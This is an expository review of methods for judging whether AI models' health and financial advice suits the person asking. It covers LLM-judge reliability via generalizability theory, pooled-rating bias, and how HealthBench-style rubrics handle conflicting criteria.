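One of the clients is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The response recommends eating a bit less, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks. Many adults could follow this safely, but it could trigger a relapse for her. The advice to see a professional if you have a history of disordered eating appears only in the last line.

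A second case is less convincing. A single father who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks what to do with a small inheritance. The response suggests putting the money in a savings account while he decides, and Kempermann and colleagues object because his cards charge more interest than savings earn. But the next step in the response includes paying off high-interest debt, such as credit cards, and the response ends by inviting him to say what he owes. Many financial advisers would probably call that adequate. The researchers still present both cases as examples of the score falling from 5 to 2 or 3.

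### When the user says more

Real users often mention something about themselves, and a model could use it to give safer advice. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. To choose the facts, they had professionals rank them by importance for safe advice and regular users of language models rank them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top-five lists shared about four facts on average, and the choice of list made no significant difference.

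Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still roughly a point below the context-blind score. Kempermann and colleagues describe the effect of disclosure as minimal, but their detailed figures suggest it was larger. With five facts disclosed, the average gap between context-blind and context-aware scores for these users fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 on finance questions. On health questions, it fell from about 2.2 points to 1.4 for Claude and 1.3 for Gemini.

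The gap probably could not have reached zero, because the measure seems to count differences in both directions. For moderately vulnerable users with finance questions, Gemini's two average scores were only 0.26 points apart, yet the reported gap was 0.71. With five facts in the prompt, the finance gap for the most vulnerable users was about the same as for the least vulnerable, whose profiles tended to raise the score. Disclosure therefore seems to have removed most of the problem for finance questions, but less of it for health questions.

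The study also assumes that people would disclose what they say they would. The 17-year-old might mention her age but leave out her anorexia, especially if she was starting to relapse.

Giving a model a few facts about the user can also make it less likely to point out which facts are missing. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five models 30 requests for advice, with and without a short summary of the user. With the summary, every model pointed out fewer missing facts and made up more facts than without it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, pointed out 2.2 missing facts per response with the summary, down from 2.6 without it.

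### Did the judge mark vulnerable users down automatically?

A judge that reads about a poor, ill and isolated person may lower the score regardless of the advice. This is a serious possibility in Kempermann and colleagues' study, because the two versions of the judge's instructions differed in more than the user profile. The context-aware version allowed the judge to score one point below the usual rules when the user was highly vulnerable, and one point above them when the user had plenty of resources. It also listed generic advice that ignores the user's constraints as an example of moderate risk, a description that fits almost any answer to a question without personal details.

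If the judge always took off that point, the deduction would explain about half of the two-point drop in the first study and could explain most of the gap that remained after users disclosed five facts.

The judge's reaction to the user profiles can't fully explain its scores. In the second study, the judge had the same profiles and instructions throughout, but its scores for highly vulnerable users rose by nearly a point when the models had more facts to work with.

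Work on other safety judges also suggests that not all extra text affects their judgments. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges explanations of recent slang and events in users' prompts. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, while explanations from other prompts did not notably hurt performance. But a definition of a slang term doesn't invite sympathy the way a description of a struggling person does. Alloula and colleagues also cite earlier work in which safety judges with access to a user's profile often made the opposite mistake and missed the danger.

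As a control to help settle the question, someone who has read the profile could write a response that suits the 17-year-old, one that gives no dieting instructions and encourages her to talk to her therapist. If the judge gave this response a 6, the original response's low score would reflect how poorly it suited her. If the judge gave it a 4, the profile itself would be lowering the scores.

The researchers also didn't compare the judge's scores with those of doctors or financial advisers, which they acknowledge as a fundamental limitation. They are somewhat reassured by finding the same pattern across three models and two subjects, but one judge produced all the scores, so a bias in that judge would also produce a consistent pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that LLM judges were unreliable at spotting safety problems in advice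 on regulated subjects such as finance, and that different judges often disagreed about the same response.

Generic advice is plausibly riskier for people with several problems at once. *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on privacy, safety and security, is consistent with this. It found potentially problematic or harmful advice in one in ten responses, often because the model hadn't taken the user's context into account. But the two-point figure depends on one judge and one set of instructions, and experts in the field might arrive at a much smaller figure.

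### Is it fair to blame the model?

Even an accurate judge might be unfair if it marks a response down for ignoring a fact the model wasn't given. The 17-year-old didn't mention anorexia in the question, and the judge was told that the model didn't know the user's background.

This depends on what the score is for. A 3 may be right as an estimate of what would happen if the girl followed the advice, whoever is at fault. A developer who saw it could move the warning to the top of the response or have the product ask for the user's age. A 3 is harder to defend as a grade for the model, since another model given the same question might have done no better.

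When the prompt doesn't show who is asking, the model can still ask a question, state its assumptions, or cover the most likely cases. A response to the coffee question could say that moderate amounts are fine for most adults and add a line for people who are pregnant or have high blood pressure.

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) rank the ways an assistant can respond to a question with more than one reading. They studied questions about Indian mutual funds, where they could compute the correct answer for every reading. One fund returned 14.72 percent a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97 percent to those who bought it through a distributor, whose commission comes out of the fund. In their view, an assistant should use what it knows about the investor. If it doesn't know how the investor bought the fund, it should give both figures,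 labeled. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data can't provide one. They treat a missing fact as relevant only if it would change the answer by more than a set amount.

Labelling both answers works well when they are two rates of return, but badly for the cancer question. Even if the response had separate sections for students and relatives, the daughter would still see the survival figures.

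Older models rarely used any of these options. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. Most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were just asked the question itself, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time.

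Newer models do better, at least with the mutual funds. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had labelled figures for both ways of buying a fund, they never chose one without saying so in the answers that Yadav and colleagues could code reliably. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had access to the investor's records and looked up the deciding fact unprompted in all 20 runs. So it seems reasonable to expect a current model to notice when such a fact is missing, though a tax record is easier to look up than a history of anorexia.

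### How a test could give credit

An ordinary judge may not notice whether a response handled uncertainty about what the question meant. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to judge 52 responses to vague questions, each of which assumed one reading without saying so. It passed 42 of them, even though it had the data and a description of every field. Its instructions were to check whether the response answered the question as asked, and in a sense each one did. Yadav and colleagues suggest supplying a correct answer for every reading, or requiring responses to state their interpretation, but they didn't test either.

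Litvak and Liu's scoring gives credit to responses that identify missing information. For each request, they listed three to five facts that a good response should either use or ask about, and two or three "decision-flip" facts that could make the usual advice unsafe. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, the first list includes the time available for training and the second includes heart conditions. Only the judge sees the lists. A similar test of the weight-loss question would put eating disorders on the second list. A response that raised the subject before giving any instructions would earn credit, even though the model had no information about the girl.

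Giving models credit for asking users questions could encourage them to ask too many. Yadav and colleagues had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, check whether its data matched the question before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to 0, and responses that asked the user a question rose from 1 to 33. When the data already contained what the user wanted, the model still asked in 21 of 53 cases.

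A test can catch this by measuring unnecessary questions separately, much as it would measure invariance separately from adaptation. *CLEAT* (2026) reports how often a model asks about vague instructions, and how often it chooses correctly between asking and answering when given a mix of vague and clear instructions. Methods with similar results on the first measure differed substantially on the second. *When and What to Ask* (2026) checks whether a model gets every necessary fact before answering, and whether it keeps asking once it has them.

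The test should also continue past the first reply, because a question can improve the assistant's help only after the user answers it. Litvak and Liu gave models a list of things they might not know about a person, such as their health, deadlines and family responsibilities. When Claude Sonnet 4 also had a summary of the user, its first replies scored 3.57 out of 5 for usefulness with the list and 3.72 without it. After a simulated user answered its questions, the scores were 3.67 with the list and 3.61 without it. These differences are small, and they come from an LLM judge and simulated users, but a test that stopped at the first reply would have ranked the version without the list higher.

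A second turn matters for the cancer question because one of the two possible mistakes is much easier to correct. The student can ask for the figures if she gets the brief answer, but the daughter can't unread the dense one. Evaluators could score each answer for both people after one more turn, then weight the scores by how often each kind of person asks. Suppose the dense answer scores 7 for the student and 2 for the daughter, while the brief answer, with its follow-up, scores 6 for both. The dense answer would have the better average only if more than 80 percent of the people who asked were students.

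A tester could separate the model's mistakes from its lack of information by having an expert answer the same question without seeing the profile. The context-aware judge would then score both responses. If the expert's response to the weight-loss question scored 5 for the 17-year-old and the model's scored 3, the model could have done better with the information it had. If both scored 3, only more information about her would have helped. This comparison would also reduce the effect of automatic markdowns, since a judge that took a point off for every vulnerable user would take it off both responses.

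## How consistently can appropriateness be rated?

A two-point gap between the scores of an expert's response and a model's means little if another judge would have reversed it. Language testers have dealt with this problem for decades because they score how appropriately people speak and write in a second language (L2). Their methods can show how much of a score depends on the response and how much on the rater.

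### Discourse completion tests

A discourse completion test describes a situation and asks the learner to supply what someone would say in it. O’Grady (2023), in *An AI Generated Test of Pragmatic Competence and Connected Speech*, traces the first systematic work on testing L2 pragmatics to the early 1990s. Test writers choose a speech act, such as a request or an apology, and set the three features that matter in politeness theory: relative power, social distance and the size of the imposition. An item might read:

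> You are taking a lecture course with 200 other students and have never spoken to the professor. Your essay is due tomorrow, but you have been ill and need another week. Write the email you would send.

The professor has power over the student, the two are strangers, and a week is a fairly large favour. Other items would vary these features, for example by having the student write to a classmate.

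Some tests offer a choice of answers. In O’Grady's example, a student returning library books learns that one is late and that there is a two-pound fine. The best answer is a brief "sorry about that", and the others are far too apologetic for the occasion. When learners write their own answers, raters often score them on a scale of five or six points. A scale for the email might look like this, with invented answers:

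| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fully appropriate | "Dear Professor Hill, I've had flu since Monday and can't finish my essay by tomorrow. Could I possibly hand it in next Friday? I can send a doctor's note." |
| 4 | Appropriate, with a small lapse in tone | "Hi Professor, I've been ill all week. Is it OK if I hand in my essay next Friday?" |
| 3 | Partly appropriate, but too direct or too formal | "I was ill, so please give me one more week." |
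| 2 | Clearly inappropriate | "I need one more week. Tell me if there is a problem." |
| 1 | Hard to tell what the writer wants | "Professor, my essay is for tomorrow but I am ill." |
| 0 | No answer, or an irrelevant one | "Thank you for the lecture." |

Raters could disagree even with descriptions and examples. Someone might give a 4 to the answer that scores 1 here if they read it as a tactful hint.

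### Why raters disagree

Taguchi (2011), in *Rater variation in the assessment of speech acts*, found that four raters shared some norms and social rules but differed on others. The raters, all native speakers of English (an African American, an Asian American and two Australians), scored requests and opinions by 48 Japanese students on a five-point scale. In interviews, they then rated 64 of the speech acts and explained their scores.

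Careful raters can still disagree if one consistently rewards hints and another consistently marks them down. Telling them to concentrate harder won't bring their scores together. Training might, if it taught them to treat hints the same way, but someone would first have to decide which rater was right.

The scale can also cause disagreement. In *Variations in Rating Scale Functioning in Assessing Speech Act Production*, a study of second-language Chinese, Li, Taguchi and Xiao (2019) found that two raters interpreted the same scale differently and that a generic scale couldn't capture the differences between speech acts. A description like "too direct" works well enough for requests, but the usual problem with an apology may be that it's too short or blames somebody else.

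### Generalizability theory

Percentage agreement and kappa measure how far two raters agree, but they don't separate the causes of disagreement or predict how many raters would be enough. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, does both. It takes the variance of a set of scores, a measure of how spread out they are, and divides it among the things that could have affected the scores, such as the response, the rater and the task.

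Suppose one rater gives three emails scores of 5, 3 and 1, and a second gives them 4, 2 and 0. The second rater is stricter, but both put the emails in the same order. A third rater gives them 3, 5 and 1, which reverses the top two. The difference in strictness matters if there is a pass mark, because the middle email might pass with the first rater and fail with the second. If the aim is only to rank the emails, the difference in strictness doesn't matter, but the third rater's different order does.

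The generalizability coefficient shows how dependably the scores rank the responses:

> coefficient = response variance / (response variance + error variance)

Response variance comes from differences between responses that are consistent across raters, while error variance comes from anything that changes how the responses rank. The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for at least 0.8.

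Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to ratings of L2 pragmatic appropriateness. In the tutorial's example, 120 learners ask a professor for more time, and people and language models score their requests from 0 to 5. Kishore generated all the data artificially, although the abstract reads like a report of real ratings. The results illustrate how the method works but are not evidence of how well any actual model rates.

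In the example, the human ratings have a response variance of 0.871 and an error variance of 0.391. With one rater, the coefficient is 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69. Averaging several raters' scores divides the error variance by the number of raters, because their errors partly cancel out. The coefficient rises to 0.82 with two raters and 0.87 with three, so the second rater helps much more than the third.

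### Prompts, models and runs

An LLM judge's score can depend on how the prompt words the rubric, which model reads it, and chance differences between runs. In Kishore's example, three models score every request with four wordings of the same rubric, five times each, which makes 7,200 ratings. Their variance divides up as follows:

| Source of variance | Variance | Percent of total |
|---|---|---|
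| Differences between responses | 1.089 | 67.5 |
| Models order the responses differently | 0.154 | 9.5 |
| Runs differ by chance | 0.108 | 6.7 |
| Some models are stricter | 0.077 | 4.8 |
| Particular prompt and model combinations order the responses differently | 0.072 | 4.5 |
| Some prompts produce stricter scores | 0.053 | 3.3 |
| Prompts order the responses differently | 0.052 | 3.2 |
| A prompt's strictness depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5 |

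Four of these sources change the order of the responses and so count as error. With *P* prompts, *M* models and *R* runs of each combination, the error variance is:

> (response × prompt) / *P* + (response × model) / *M* + (response × prompt × model) / (*P* × *M*) + run / (*P* × *M* × *R*)

For a single call to one model, the four terms add up to 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. Running the same prompt on the same model five times divides only the last term by five, which raises the coefficient to 0.78. Even with an unlimited number of runs, the coefficient would stay just below 0.80, because the other three terms would not change.

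Other ways of spending a few calls work better:

| Prompts | Models | Runs of each | Calls per response | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

A call to a second model reduces chance variation as much as a rerun does, and it also averages out the first model's peculiar preferences. A second prompt has a similar advantage over a rerun, because it averages out the effects of the first prompt's wording. For a fixed number of calls, a new model or prompt is therefore at least as useful as a rerun, provided that the new model is as good a judge as the old one.

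Many researchers check only whether repeated runs agree, which measures how well a score would hold up on a rerun but not whether a different model would produce similar results. In the example, Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was high, between 0.91 and 0.94 for every combination of prompt and model, yet a researcher who switched models would get a noticeably different ranking.

Kishore uses four prompts, three models and one run in the example, but a real study would need its own pilot. Three models are also too few to estimate how much models differ in general. The variance from differences in the models' strictness is estimated at 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Because extra prompts are easy to add, Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings and having two experts check that they all request the same thing.

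The right coefficient also depends on what a researcher wants to claim. If the claim is only about these three models' ratings, differences between the models no longer count as error, and the coefficient for 12 calls rises from 0.93 to 0.98. If the scores will be compared with a pass mark, differences in strictness also count as error. The coefficient for that case, called dependability, is 0.90 for 12 calls and 0.67 for one.

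### What real ratings show

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges decide whether 141 responses were safe and worked out how much each source contributed to the uncertainty in the average score. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording alone and chance differences between runs each contributed less than 0.5 percent, though differences in how wording affected each judge added 12.4 percent. Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five prompts and eight runs of each would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error only slightly further.

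A second source of error is the task. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), Song, Lee and Jiao analysed scores for 30 students of Mandarin, who each wrote two stories and two replies to emails. Two trained people and seven language models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. The models were least reliable on the emails, with a coefficient of 0.51 compared with 0.65 on the stories. For people, the coefficients were 0.72 on the emails and 0.76 on the stories.

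Song and colleagues suggest that emails are harder for models because they depend on subtle real-world context. This is plausible, but the scores covered overall writing quality, with priority given to completing the task, so they don't measure appropriateness separately. The models were also a mixed group, and the oldest may have caused much of the disagreement.

The study also shows how much a coefficient depends on what the score is supposed to predict. These are the figures for one rater scoring one email:

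| What the score should predict | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater's score for the same email | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Scores from other raters on other emails | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Raters agreed well about each email, but a student who did well on one did not necessarily do well on the next. *Analyzing Dependability and Bias in WDCT and DSAT* reports a similar result for 110 students in Iran who took a written discourse completion test. Much of the variance came from the items and how they interacted with individual students. An assistant may be just as uneven, so agreement among raters that it wrote a good condolence letter is little evidence of how well it would turn down an invitation.

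An evaluator can respond by adding more situations, but with only one judge this helps only up to a limit. A judge that generally likes one assistant's style will keep favoring that assistant however many questions are added. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the limit from 350,000 judgments of assistants' responses. In this analysis the assistants take the place of the learners' requests, so the coefficient measures how dependably a benchmark ranks assistants. On questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, the coefficient for a single judge scoring responses from 0 to 5 could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the judge scored. The limit rose to 0.80 when Anand left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate.

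Asking judges which of two responses was better raised the limit to 0.99. The judges evidently agreed much more about which assistant was better than about how many points each deserved. But an assistant won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so an evaluator has to show each pair in both orders. The judges were comparing general quality, and judges might disagree more about which response fits a situation.

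### When a low coefficient isn't the judge's fault

The coefficient also depends on how varied the responses are. If the response variance in Kishore's example were only a quarter as large, because the learners were all about equally good, the coefficient for a single call would fall from 0.74 to 0.41, even though the judge would be just as precise.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same problem with KR-20, an older reliability statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7 percent of its verdicts wrong. Its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.52, which looks poor, but the error-free answer key also had a KR-20 of 0.52. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only the variety of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to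 0.68.

This matters when comparing the best assistants, whose replies may be similar in quality. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between assistants accounted for 2 to 4 percent of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets. A low coefficient in such a comparison may mean the assistants are about equally good. A tester can check the judge by adding some plainly unsuitable replies. If the judge consistently scores these low, it can at least detect large differences.

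### ChatGPT as a rater of spoken pragmatics

For *Exploring the potential of AI for pragmatics instruction* (2024), Lee and Cook gave ChatGPT 144 discourse completion items that varied in power, social distance and imposition. Human raters marked its apologies down on appropriateness, politeness and language use, but not its requests or refusals.

In *AI-based L2 Pragmatic Speaking Assessment* (Youn, 2025), five trained raters and ChatGPT-5 scored speaking tasks completed by fifty learners of English. Youn used many-facet Rasch measurement, which estimates each learner's ability after adjusting for how strict the raters are and how hard the items are.

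ChatGPT was more consistent than the human raters, but its estimates of the learners' ability correlated only moderately with theirs and covered a narrower range. It tended to focus on explicit features, such as stock phrases and whether the learner had met the conditions set in the task. It was inconsistent in judging off-task answers and implicit social aspects of what learners said.

A rater like this might give the email "I was ill, so please give me one more week" much the same score as a more tactful one, since both contain a reason and a "please". Its scores could still be very consistent from run to run. This single study covered one model and 50 learners, but it is direct evidence that a model can rate more consistently than people while judging appropriateness differently from them.

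### Pooled ratings can flatter a judge

Researchers comparing an LLM judge with human raters usually need a single human score for each response, so they take the mean or median of several people's ratings. This can make the judge look better than the people it is compared with.

Suppose three people rate the dense answer to the cancer question from 1 to 5 without knowing who asked. One imagines the daughter and gives it 1, one imagines the student and gives it 5, and the third can't decide and gives it 3. A judge that also gives it 3 matches the median exactly, while any two of the people differ by at least two points. The judge seems to predict human ratings better than any person does, although 3 is the wrong score for both askers.

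*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using three sets of ratings from software engineering. In one, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages that people disagreed about most, Krippendorff's alpha among the six was 0.40. GPT-4's alpha with their median rating was 0.63, so it appears to agree with the median much better than the people agreed with each other.

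But the two figures measure different things, because GPT-4 was compared with a median and the people with one another. A median is easier to agree with, since it smooths out individual quirks. He and colleagues therefore compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five. This gave an alpha of 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Over all 400 messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 and the held-out person 0.78.

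Selecting the responses that people disagree about creates a second problem, because it guarantees low agreement among them. The judge's ratings aren't used in the selection, so they aren't affected in the same way. On the code summaries whose content people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out person by 0.43. When He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, this person also came out ahead, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

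Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, also scored below the held-out person overall on each of the three benchmarks. The data concern code, and judges may do better or worse at rating appropriateness. But the statistical problem arises wherever researchers pool ratings that differ, and Taguchi's interviews suggest that ratings of appropriateness often differ.

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping every person's ratings and reporting how a held-out person would have performed. The individual ratings can also help explain disagreements that the median would hide. If the scores for the dense answer cluster at 1 and 5, the raters may be picturing different askers or following the norms of different communities.

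### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

A high coefficient shows that raters order the responses in the same way, but not that the order reflects appropriateness. To demonstrate this, Kishore built a length bias into the simulated ratings. For every 9.5 extra words in a request, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores.

The usual checks did not reveal the models' preference for longer responses. The average of the 12 model scores correlated at 0.88 with the average human score, and the models' mean score was almost the same as the people's. The preference even raised the generalizability coefficient, because all the models shared it and the formula treats any shared preference as a real difference between responses. Adding more models of the same kind would have raised the coefficient further. Kishore found the flaw by subtracting the human scores from the models'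 scores and checking whether the difference grew with length. A tester could do the same for stock phrases, which Youn's results suggest ChatGPT may overvalue.

Comparing models with human raters finds only the models' flaws that people don't share. Human scores in the example also rose with length, and some of that may be deserved, since a polite request often needs a few extra words to give a reason or apologise for the trouble. But if people also gave credit for padding, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. A tester could check by writing two versions of the same email, one with an extra sentence that adds neither information nor courtesy, and giving them to different raters. If both people and models score the padded version higher, they are all rewarding length.

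## What can a rubric leave out?

Evaluators use rubrics partly to stop raters from rewarding things like length. Raters give points only for what the rubric lists, so they should give none for padding, but they also give none for a good quality that nobody thought to list.

### How HealthBench scores a response

HealthBench is a set of about 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Each one ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading these replies, most of them specific to one conversation, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A reply gains points for doing what a good reply should do and loses points for errors and dangerous advice.

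An LLM judge considers one criterion at a time and decides only whether the reply meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the rest of the calculation. The score for a conversation is:

> points for all the criteria the reply meets / total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric for someone with chest pain gives 9 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for telling them not to drive, 3 for plain language, and −8 for suggesting that they wait and see. A reply's score is its points divided by 17, the total of the positive points. A plainly worded reply that recommends an ambulance but doesn't mention driving scores 12/17, or 0.71. A plainly worded reply that warns against driving but suggests waiting an hour scores (5 + 3 − 8)/17, or 0. A model's final score is its average over all conversations, and a negative average counts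 as zero.

The criteria are often very specific. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews. Of the 41,180 criteria in that study, 35,028 each applied to only one conversation. The others were shared across conversations, such as one on referring people to emergency care.

Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The last two are the most relevant to contextual appropriateness. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes context awareness as how well a response adapts its advice to the user's circumstances and implicit needs. Communication quality concerns how the response delivers its content.

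For current scores, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of the conversations to Japan and tested 18 models on them. The table shows the five commercial models and the average for all 18:

| Score out of 100 | Overall | Accuracy | Context awareness | Communication quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63 | 69 | 61 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 66 | 56 | 69 |
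| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57 | 65 | 67 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50 | 58 | 52 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49 | 59 | 38 | 75 |
| Average of 18 models | 45 | 51 | 38 | 58 |

Context awareness had the lowest average of the five axes. GPT-6 Luna did best on communication, but the overall score is a poor guide to it, partly because only 75 of the 1,022 criteria concern communication. Another 162 concern context awareness, and 743 concern accuracy or completeness.

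The original HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) left it out of an index of medical benchmarks because eight models' scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points out of 100. The index uses HealthBench Professional instead, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. On that test, the ten leading models had a median pass rate of 80 percent on criteria about adapting to context and resources, but only 66 percent on criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification. Hisada and colleagues count gathering context as part of context awareness, which may be why their scores are low. Models may use the facts they have fairly well but often fail to ask for missing ones. However, the 80 percent figure is based on few criteria, since only 27 of the 2,331 rubric items and checkpoints that *InclusionMed*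 classified test adaptation to context and resources.

### Same words, same score

A HealthBench score depends on the conversation, the response and the rubric. If the student and the daughter type the same question about pancreatic cancer and receive the same answer, and the evaluator uses the same rubric for both, the two scores will be the same except for chance differences between the judge's runs.

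The table gives a rubric for the question, with one set of weights for each asker:

| Criterion | Dense answer | Brief answer | Weight for the student | Weight for the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the five-year survival rate | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Gives a median survival time | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledges that the news is hard | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
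| Lets the asker choose whether to hear the figures | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the student's weights, the dense answer beats the brief one by 0.70 to 0.30. With the daughter's weights, the brief answer wins by the same margin, although the judge's verdict on every criterion is the same. An evaluator who used the same weights for both people, whether the student's or the daughter's, would choose the wrong answer for one of them. Giving every criterion a weight of 0.25 would produce a tie, which wouldn't identify the better answer for either person.

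Changing the weights may not be enough. An answer that said "I'm so sorry" and then gave all the figures would meet three of the four criteria. With the daughter's weights it would score 0.65, nearly as much as the brief answer, though she would still have to read the figures. A rubric writer could lower that score by giving negative points for figures she hadn't asked for. The student's rubric should give positive points for the same figures, so the same feature can count for or against an answer depending on who is asking.

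### Three possible omissions

A rubric-based evaluation can miss the daughter's needs for three different reasons, and each has its own remedy.

An evaluation may not tell the judge who is asking, and the judge can then only guess whether an answer suits that person. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, gives its judges the patient's full profile and the scenario, which the assistant doesn't see. The judges use these facts when they apply the shared criteria. One criterion is a neutral tone without "presumptuous empathy". A judge who knew from the profile that the user was a medical student revising could tell that saying "I'm sorry" to her would be presumptuous.

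Alternatively, a rubric may have no criterion for how well a response fits the user's situation. Telling a judge about that situation can change its scores, but it shouldn't if the rubric covers only survival figures. A judge that followed such a rubric would give the dense answer full marks even when it knew about the daughter's father. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, has a category for criteria that users expect but never state. Rubric writers seem especially likely to forget these, because they aren't in the user's question.

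The survey classifies HealthBench's criteria as atomic, meaning each has a yes-or-no answer. Such criteria are easier to check, but they don't record how well a response meets them. For example, "Sorry to hear that" and a thoughtful sentence about the father could both pass the criterion on hard news and earn the same points.

Finally, the rubric may contain the right criteria but no rule for deciding which matters more in a given case. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers three sets of weights for this purpose. Communication counts for 5 percent in the sets for diagnostic reasoning and health records, and 15 percent in the set for communication and safety. An evaluator who picks one has at least made the priority public. Many rubrics have no weights, so the judge has to settle any conflict between criteria without guidance.

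### When the criteria conflict

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose a test of whether a rubric determines which of two responses wins. The test subtracts the second response's score from the first's and finds the smallest and largest differences possible under the weights the rubric allows. If both differences are above zero, the first response wins whatever the weights. If both are below zero, the second wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

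Suppose the cancer rubric allows both sets of weights in the table and everything between them. The dense answer's lead then ranges from +0.40 to −0.40, so neither answer wins under all of them. If a developer building a revision app required the two figures to carry at least 60 percent of the weight, the dense answer would win by at least 0.20 under every weighting still allowed.

Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when a judge names a winner anyway without stating the extra assumption it needs. The verdict may still be right. A judge might reasonably guess that frightened relatives often ask such questions, and so prefer the brief answer. But if the judge doesn't mention this guess, a developer may think the preference came from the rubric.

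To measure this, the researchers built TradeoffBench from simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers or converting units. Its five criteria are whether a response is correct, complete, concise and in the right format, and whether it includes a required word. A program can check all five, so the researchers know which criteria each response meets.

In the main test, the judges received a list showing which response had done better on each criterion and a rule for choosing between them, so they didn't have to read the responses. A response could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on some criterion, the judge had to call the result undetermined. The rule also prohibited inventing weights for the criteria or choosing the response that had won more of them.

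Six open-weight models that were not using reasoning broke the rule in 9 percent (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81 percent (GLM-4-9B) of 1,345 conflicts. They made no mistakes on the 2,855 comparisons without a conflict. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the models repeated 577 of their unsupported choices, all of which favoured the response that had won more criteria.

Counting criteria this way gives more weight to whichever concern the rubric writer splits into more parts. If four criteria cover survival figures and one covers the daughter's feelings, the dense answer would score higher because of how the writer divided the list.

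Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But a model can't use reasoning to find out which criterion has priority if nobody has decided. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the full text of 200 pairs of conflicting responses, in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it picked one in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of them (29.8 percent of the total) it gave no reason why one criterion should outweigh another. The two sets of instructions also used different output formats, which may explain part of the difference.

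GPT-6.1 Sol stated its assumptions more often when it compared 73 pairs of answers to ordinary prompts. In 36 cases where the trade-off was unspecified, it found a conflict and named a winner, and it stated its priority in 29 of them. The 29.8 percent figure may therefore overstate the problem for everyday questions.

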